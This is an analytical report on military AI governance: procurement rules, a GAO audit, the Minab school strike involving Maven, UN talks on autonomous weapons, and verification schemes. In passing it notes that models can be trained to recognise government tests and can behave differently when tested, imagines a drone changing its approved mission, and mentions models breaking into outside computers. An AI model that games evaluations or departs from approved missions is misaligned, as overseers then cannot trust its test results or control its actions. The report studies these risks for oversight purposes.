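| Instrument | Who must act | What it changes directly |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 1533 and 6603 of the US defence act | Agencies | What officials know about the models they use |
| US ban on DeepSeek and similar suppliers | The Pentagon | What it buys |
| Executive Order 14409 | Agencies, with developers free to join | What officials know about hacking ability, and when |
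| Alignment Project, Safeguarded AI and DARPA programmes | Researchers | What everyone knows about possible methods |
| EU duties for the largest models | Developers | Testing and risk reduction, which may require retraining |
| China's rules for public chatbots | Developers | Training data, training and filters |
| US superintelligence bill, if passed | Developers | Whether they may train some models at all |

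Of these governments, China has the most direct influence on training, but it has used that influence mainly to control political content. The EU can require developers to reduce risks but lets them choose whether to do so through training or through filters and monitoring. American purchasing rules work mostly through incentives. For example, the neutrality clauses in federal contracts can require a supplier to correct a biased model.

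A simple calculation shows when an incentive would be strong enough. Suppose that retraining a model to pass a government test would cost *C*, that the contract is worth *V* in profit, and that retraining would cut the chance of losing the contract by *q*. The developer gains financially from retraining if

*qV* > *C*

If losing a contract would cost a company $100 million and retraining its model costs $10 million, retraining pays once it cuts the chance of losing the contract by more than ten percentage points. Section 1533 does not require that a company lose its contract if its model does badly, so a poor result could carry almost no risk of that loss, even if the assessment is excellent. The Pentagon could raise the risk by publishing a standard and refusing to buy models that fall short.

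A strict standard would also give developers an incentive to train models to recognise the test, so the Pentagon would need to compare test results with how models behave in deployment.

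## Do the systems that armed forces use follow the written goals?

Little is public about how military AI behaves in service. The main evidence is an American audit, a British progress report and press accounts of one disastrous strike in the 2026 war with Iran. The first two deal mostly with staff and procedures. The strike shows more about what can happen when AI helps choose targets, but the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

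### The audit of ten Pentagon projects

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied how the Pentagon applies "responsible AI", meaning its ethical principles and the procedures for applying them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, traces these procedures to a 2021 memorandum by the deputy defence secretary. The memorandum set six "tenets", and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

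The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the five military services, two intelligence agencies, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and the agency that counters weapons of mass destruction. Their projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Officials answered between June and August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), so the survey could not measure the effect of Hegseth's January 2026 strategy.

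| What officials reported | Projects out of 10 |
|---|---|
| At least one step to apply the governance tenet | 10 |
| An oversight body, set up or begun in guidance | 9 |
| Steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
| Operational risks identified | 6 |
| No requirements that matched the tenets | 4 |

The department did best at creating committees. The doubts about monitoring matter more for alignment, since tests before deployment can fail to show that a system has the wrong objective. The figure for risks is harder to interpret, because a team that found risks may have looked harder than the four that reported none.

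The answers are officials' descriptions of their own projects, not test results. The auditors also covered only ten projects, while the Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. Even if the auditors had picked the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. GAO warned against applying its results to the whole department.

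Officials gave several reasons for the gaps. The Marine Corps respondent said that responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. An Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during that time.

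The division in charge of responsible AI had also filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email but had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). An earlier GAO recommendation, that the Pentagon set a timetable for defining its AI workforce, was also still open in September 2025.

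The audit also records a change in what "responsible" means. According to GAO, Hegseth's strategy "clarified" that responsible AI uses models without usage policies that may limit lawful military work. Under this definition, switching to a supplier with fewer restrictions could make a project more responsible.

### Britain's progress report

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises what its organisations reported after the ministry issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI. Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the company that makes steel parts for submarines, had each named a senior officer for responsible AI. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry had developed its toolkit for assessing ethical risk, and its panel of external and internal advisers had met ten times.

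The ministry says all this is at a "formative stage". Every organisation reported difficulty finding enough qualified people, which the ministry calls its most significant challenge. It also says that turning general policy into guidance for particular systems is still under way, and that organisations need more consistent contract terms. Some organisations lack the experience to judge what suppliers offer.

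The ministry set out to measure how mature its organisations were, not how its AI behaved. The senior officers are not responsible for assuring individual systems, and the report doesn't state how many systems were assessed, rejected or withdrawn. It concludes that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity", but gives no figures for either. The ministry could publish how many projects it rated as a major risk or above, and how many of those it stopped, without revealing what any project does.

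### Maven and the Minab school

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, they struck 13,000 targets within a month, including more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, a platform powered by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon began its Maven project in 2017 to detect and identify objects in images and video. The platform it used in Iran also combines intelligence to help commanders choose targets.

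On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, puts the death toll at 157 or more and has identified 123 of the dead as children aged 13 or younger. The school shared a walled compound with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had been part of that base until its conversion more than a decade earlier.

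The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had reached a preliminary finding by March that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. The government has not officially accepted this finding. By June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base, and President Trump said that month, "I don't think it was us."

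The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the error may have happened. A US official said an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years earlier, but that the discovery did not reach the people who develop targets. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, said its list of protected sites was known to be out of date. Hegseth had cut the office, which stopped its work updating the list.

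Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who blamed old satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline overstates AI's role, since the officials blamed several causes.

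Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Nothing published so far contradicts this, but it is weak reassurance while the relevant records stay secret, and Palantir has an interest in the answer. Maven reportedly also ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

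The formal investigation began in March. Central Command, which ran the American campaign and commissioned the investigation, was reviewing the findings by early July, and Hegseth promised to release them "when the appropriate time is right". The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, whereas it took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. A United Nations mission has cited grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime.

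### Data, human review or the model?

The reported causes of the strike call for different remedies.

| Kind of error | What sources have reported about Minab | Goal that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Old images, an analyst's finding that did not spread, an outdated list of protected sites | "Traceable": data that staff can audit |
| Human review | Ignored warnings, over-reliance on AI, too few staff | "Responsible": appropriate judgement and care |
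| Model | A recommendation to strike the site, with no public evidence of a wrong objective | "Reliable" and, in newer American policy, "steerable" |

If Maven's records listed the school as part of the base, even a system perfectly aligned with its commander's intentions would still have recommended it as a target, because better alignment would not have corrected the data. Investigators could test this by correcting the record and running the system again. If it still recommended the school, the fault would lie at least partly in the model; otherwise, the data would be the more likely cause. The Pentagon has not said whether anyone has tried this.

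Alignment goals could still have helped if officials had asked for more. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. A system that does this is aligned with the people who set that objective, even if a long list of targets is bad for the war effort. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, said that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them".

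Such a feature might have caught this error. The school had a website and had been visible online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. A commander who wants to hit only military targets would want a system that searches for evidence against its own recommendation and shows the reviewer how old its newest image is. Engineers can build and test both features.

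Human review is harder to assess without the Pentagon's records. The pace alone, a thousand targets in a day or one every 86 seconds, doesn't prove that the reviews were careless, because many people can work at once and planners may have prepared some of the targets beforehand. If each review took half an hour, about 63 people could review 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. The reported staff cuts and ignored warnings are more worrying, although those reports also come from unnamed officials.

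David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, that shows only that someone had the chance to stop the strike. Feldstein argues that reviewers have so little time that mistakes are inevitable. If reviewers wrongly approved only one target in a thousand, 13,000 strikes would still include about 13 mistakes.

Human reviewers also make serious errors without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. Lewis says civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody checks, and that AI that copies existing practice can make the same error faster.

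Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This will help only if the new checks use different information. Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of bad targets. Only 1 per cent get past both if the checks fail independently, but nearly 10 per cent do if both rely on the same outdated database.

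Another incident involved a clearer model error. *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) relays a report that a human analyst relied on false claims from an AI model. The "truth-seeking" principle addresses that kind of error, but the White House's rules do not apply it to national security systems. The analyst also failed to check the claims, so better review might have caught them. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, which is difficult if the machine is usually right.

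### Why outsiders struggle to judge compliance

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to answering this question. GAO notes that the Pentagon, unlike other federal agencies, does not have to submit an inventory of its AI projects. The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published only a redacted version of its evaluation of AI governance. Outsiders studying China's armed forces rely on procurement notices, which don't show how the systems behave.

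Some of this secrecy is justified, but classification doesn't explain why legislators with access to classified information know so little about Minab. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information about it.

The software also changes faster than auditors can report on it. GAO's audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, and officials had answered the survey more than a year before the audit came out. At the pace Hegseth has ordered, even an accurate finding may describe a model the armed forces have already replaced. GAO pointed out in 2022 that AI needs continuous monitoring to make sure it works as intended, and an occasional audit cannot provide that.

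Even an auditor with full access would struggle to decide whether a project complies, because the principles include no measurable standard for compliance. Alissa Czyz, who directed the American audit, told NPR that the tenets are "a memo", not a binding instruction. An auditor can count oversight bodies, but the total would include both a body that meets once a year and approves everything and one that rejects half of what it reviews. A requirement that no target be based on an image more than 90 days old would be easier to audit, and officials would have to decide in advance how much speed they would give up to meet it.

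## What have states agreed that all AI systems must respect?

Rival governments have agreed on three goals for military AI, although they have no reliable way to check one another's systems. They say that armed forces should use AI within the law of war, that people should remain responsible for the use of force, and that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions before an attack. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed that this law covers autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. A CCW expert group set out both points in more detail in September 2026. The third goal appears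 in a 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents.

| Goal | Main text | Who accepted it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the law of war | Expert group's report, September 2026 | CCW parties by consensus, including the US, China, Russia and India | The report is not binding, but the law of war is |
| Human responsibility for force | The same report, building on the 2019 principles | The same states | The report is not binding, but existing law holds states and individuals responsible |
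| Human control of nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi's statement, November 2024 | The US and China | None |

These texts place duties on states and officials, not on machines. Like the national principles, they do not specify what a model should do when its instructions conflict.

### Who decides to use nuclear weapons?

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The statement was not a treaty and created no body to monitor it, so either country could abandon it without any formal step.

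The 2024 statement is also narrow, since it requires only that a person make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose an AI system mistakenly detects 40 approaching missiles, and a president has ten minutes to respond. If the president orders a launch, the decision still meets that requirement. A 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France would also cover the warning, because it promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision.

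Nuclear-armed states have resisted going further. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that all of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. They likely did so because they do not want others to set conditions on how they run their arsenals.

The 2024 pledge may still hold better than most, because few leaders would want to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The main exception is leaders who fear a surprise attack would kill them before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, though it reportedly left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

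### The American declaration and the summits

The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. More than 50 states endorsed it, but not China or Russia. The endorsing states agreed, without legal obligation, to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, test it throughout its life, and be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The final version dropped an early version's provision on human control of nuclear decisions.

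The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each produced a non-binding document.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

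Only 35 of the 85 states at A Coruña signed on the day. The later total comes from the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). That list includes three nuclear-armed states: Britain, France and Pakistan.

The A Coruña document (REAIM, 2026) is the most practical of the three. REAIM asked states to keep audit trails, report incidents, train operators before they use a system, and approve each system only for uses they have tested. It also said that AI that advises commanders should support human judgement, not replace it. The document lists loss of control among the risks and warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for assuring it, a problem that older declarations largely ignored.

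Neither Washington nor Beijing had to give a formal reason for declining to sign. Tension between the United States and its European allies made some other governments hesitate, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

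The United States had already become more hostile to such texts. It supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. American diplomats feared an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

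China's delegate at A Coruña said that weapons should always remain under human control, which is close to what the document asked for. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays an explanation from Jin Liang, a reporter at the state-run Beijing Daily. Jin wrote that China found "responsible use" too vague and feared that the rules would preserve Western countries' lead. He wrote that the United States refused because it wanted to protect its own lead, and he thought both countries doubted that anyone could verify or enforce the commitments. This is a journalist's interpretation, and it is more generous to China than to the United States.

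The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals may both be safer if neither fields poorly tested weapons, but each fears being the only one to hold back. Some Americans think the United States would end up in that position. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, argues that AI regulation would disadvantage America because China has a history of avoiding enforcement of its agreements. The institute's evidence comes from trade deals, so it is only a rough guide to how China would treat a limit on weapons.

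### What the UN draft required

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its task was to agree on the elements of a possible "instrument", a term that leaves open whether the result would be legally binding.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep such weapons within the law. States would provide this control in several ways:

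- a human assessment of whether the attack is lawful, with regard for ethics
- limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables itself
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.

The last of these comes closest to a rule about alignment. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack radars, and the drone learns in flight that destroying vehicles near a radar also disables the radar. If it then starts attacking vehicles, it has changed the mission that a person approved. A limit on area or duration would not prevent this, because the drone might stay within both limits.

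The group also had to decide which weapons its text covered. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said in a session transcribed by the United Nations that the test was what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon with an autonomous mode would therefore be covered even if an army promised not to use that mode. A weapon that picks individual tanks to attack would also be covered, even if a person had chosen enemy tanks as the general class of target. The chair distinguished this from an attack on a particular formation that personnel had identified themselves.

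### The changes of September 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September, after the United States and Russia had secured large changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that they had removed a requirement for people to review targets that AI selects. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), which also summarises the Post's account, adds that the two countries each used about ten lawyers to revise the text in a closed meeting on the last day, and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

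According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final report also dropped references to ethics, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It kept a description of autonomous weapons, the need for human control and judgement, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war.

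The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting the following week, France listed points on which the experts still had work to do, including limits on a weapon changing its own mission and the technical details of testing. The deletions were therefore concentrated in the provisions most relevant to misalignment.

American officials object that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons, and Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reports that Russia, India and Turkey also prefer something closer to guidelines than a treaty. The US objection has some merit, because an indiscriminate attack is unlawful whatever weapon is used, and a detailed rule could become outdated. But existing law does not specify how much a commander must know about a trained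 system before relying on it to tell a tank from a bus. Including words such as "reliability" and "predictability" would at least have raised that question.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. China welcomed the report and asked for a next step acceptable to everyone. Austria found the result well below its expectations and wanted negotiations to begin, as did South Africa and Switzerland. The United States proposed several more years of work, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law.

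### The review conference

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority cannot overrule a single objector.

The parties met in Geneva in November to choose the next step. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account, though from the perspective of someone who wants a treaty. A majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Over the last night, its supporters replaced "protocol" with "instrument" and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". In the early hours of 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

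The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Any party can block that recommendation too.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one among themselves outside the CCW. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and a similar one would probably not include the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons. It could still put pressure on those states, because companies and allied forces that had accepted the ban might refuse to help build or operate such weapons. South Africa wants binding rules but warned that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions.

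### Proposals for advanced AI in general

The agreements on weapons would not cover a civilian model that breaks into outside computers, as several did in 2026. Three proposals in November addressed advanced AI more broadly.

The Paris Call, which France's president, Emmanuel Macron, convened on 9 November, is the only one governments have signed. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Others can still join. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA objected that the call is too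 weak. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

The companies' signatures may matter more than the governments' because most of the leading developers are in countries that did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic, which did sign, can change how they train and test their models without waiting for a law. But Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so a signatory that delayed a model for extra testing could lose customers to a competitor that had made no commitment.

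Britain wants to bring more of the major powers into an agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Three weeks earlier, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) had reported that Britain planned to take AI standards to the G20. The United States, China, Russia and India all belong to the G20, which gives it a clear advantage over the Paris Call. But like the CCW, the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding, so Burnham may face the same choice between broad membership and precise wording.

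On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Such deadlines are hard to meet. In 2023 he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but governments have not yet agreed to negotiate one. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor would have to lead the work.

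### Why human control is hard to verify

States can verify some weapons limits because the weapons are large and hard to hide. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's declared missiles, bombers and warheads up to 18 times a year. Between inspections, they could monitor silos and submarine bases by satellite.

Satellite photographs cannot show whether a state is keeping a pledge of human control, because the pledge concerns software and how people use it. Two drones may look identical although only one waits for an operator's approval, and the difference may be a single setting that a technician can change after the inspectors leave. Even if an operator must press a button, an inspector also needs to know what information the operator saw, how long the decision took, and whether the operator ever says no.

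The A Coruña document suggests confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce suspicion. States would explain their policies and how they review new weapons, visit one another's research centres, hold joint exercises and set up crisis hotlines. A hotline could prevent a malfunctioning drone from starting a war, even between states that do not trust each other. But states would learn about one another's activities only what each chose to tell or show them.

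A stronger method would check records of real attacks. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a version of this in 2013, which could work as follows:

1. For each attack, the weapon's control system stores what the operator saw, what the operator approved and when.
2. Software turns the record into a short code, in effect a fingerprint, which changes completely if anyone alters the record.
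3. The state gives the code to an international body but keeps the record secret.
4. If someone questions the attack, the state shows the record to inspectors, who recalculate the code and check that it matches.

Inspectors would not need to see every record. Suppose that operators gave no real consideration to 5 per cent of a state's attacks, and that the records reveal this. If inspectors chose 60 records at random, the chance that they would find at least one such case is

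1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95 per cent

The code proves that nobody changed a record, but not that the record was accurate. A state could also leave its most secret weapons out of the system or refuse to open the records after a disputed strike. The US government has not released its findings on the strike that hit the school in Minab, so it seems very unlikely to show its targeting records to a rival.

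Some researchers propose monitoring the specialised chips that developers use to train frontier models. Under a scheme Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of a model's parameters, and inspectors would compare it with the developer's account of the training. This could reveal a very large training run that a developer had hidden or misdescribed. It would not show which objective the model had learned, and the developer could later adapt the model with far fewer chips. Inspectors could test the finished model, but some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

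Governments also disagree about how much they should reveal. Before the expert group adopted its report, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data. Inspectors would find both useful, but so would an enemy looking for ways to deceive a weapon.

### Does vague wording help?

Vague wording allowed rivals to keep working on the same text. In den Bosch argued that the talks had moved delegations from political positions to legal, military and technical questions, and that the agreed elements put future work in a stronger position than ever. There is some evidence for this, since the parties had no agreed description of an autonomous weapon in 2019 but had one seven years later. Human Rights Watch criticised the deletions but still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Transformer's *A false choice risks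 undermining action on autonomous weapons* argues that states have wrongly treated the matter as a choice between a binding treaty and nothing.

Critics reply that the shared words hide disagreement. Turkey accepted the report's phrase "control and human judgment" on the understanding that it created no new legal standard, did not require constant direct control, and should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Austria accepted the same report but wanted it to become the basis for a binding instrument. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called November's result "an empty agreement".

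Two states could endorse the September report and still disagree about whether a person controlled a weapon. Suppose an army sends a drone to search 100 square kilometres for six hours and attack any radar it finds, with no radio link to its operator. Russia could say that a person controlled the drone by choosing the area and the type of target. A state that demands meaningful human control might say that nobody controlled it after launch. The report's general call for control and judgement would not settle the disagreement.

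The critics are right about human control, but the description of autonomous weapons is progress, because states cannot limit these weapons until they agree on what counts as one. The expert group could test whether states also agree on human control by asking each to apply the wording to the same dozen cases and publish its answers. Governments could do this without revealing source code, and the answers would show which cases they already agree on before they have to decide in 2028 whether to make anything binding.
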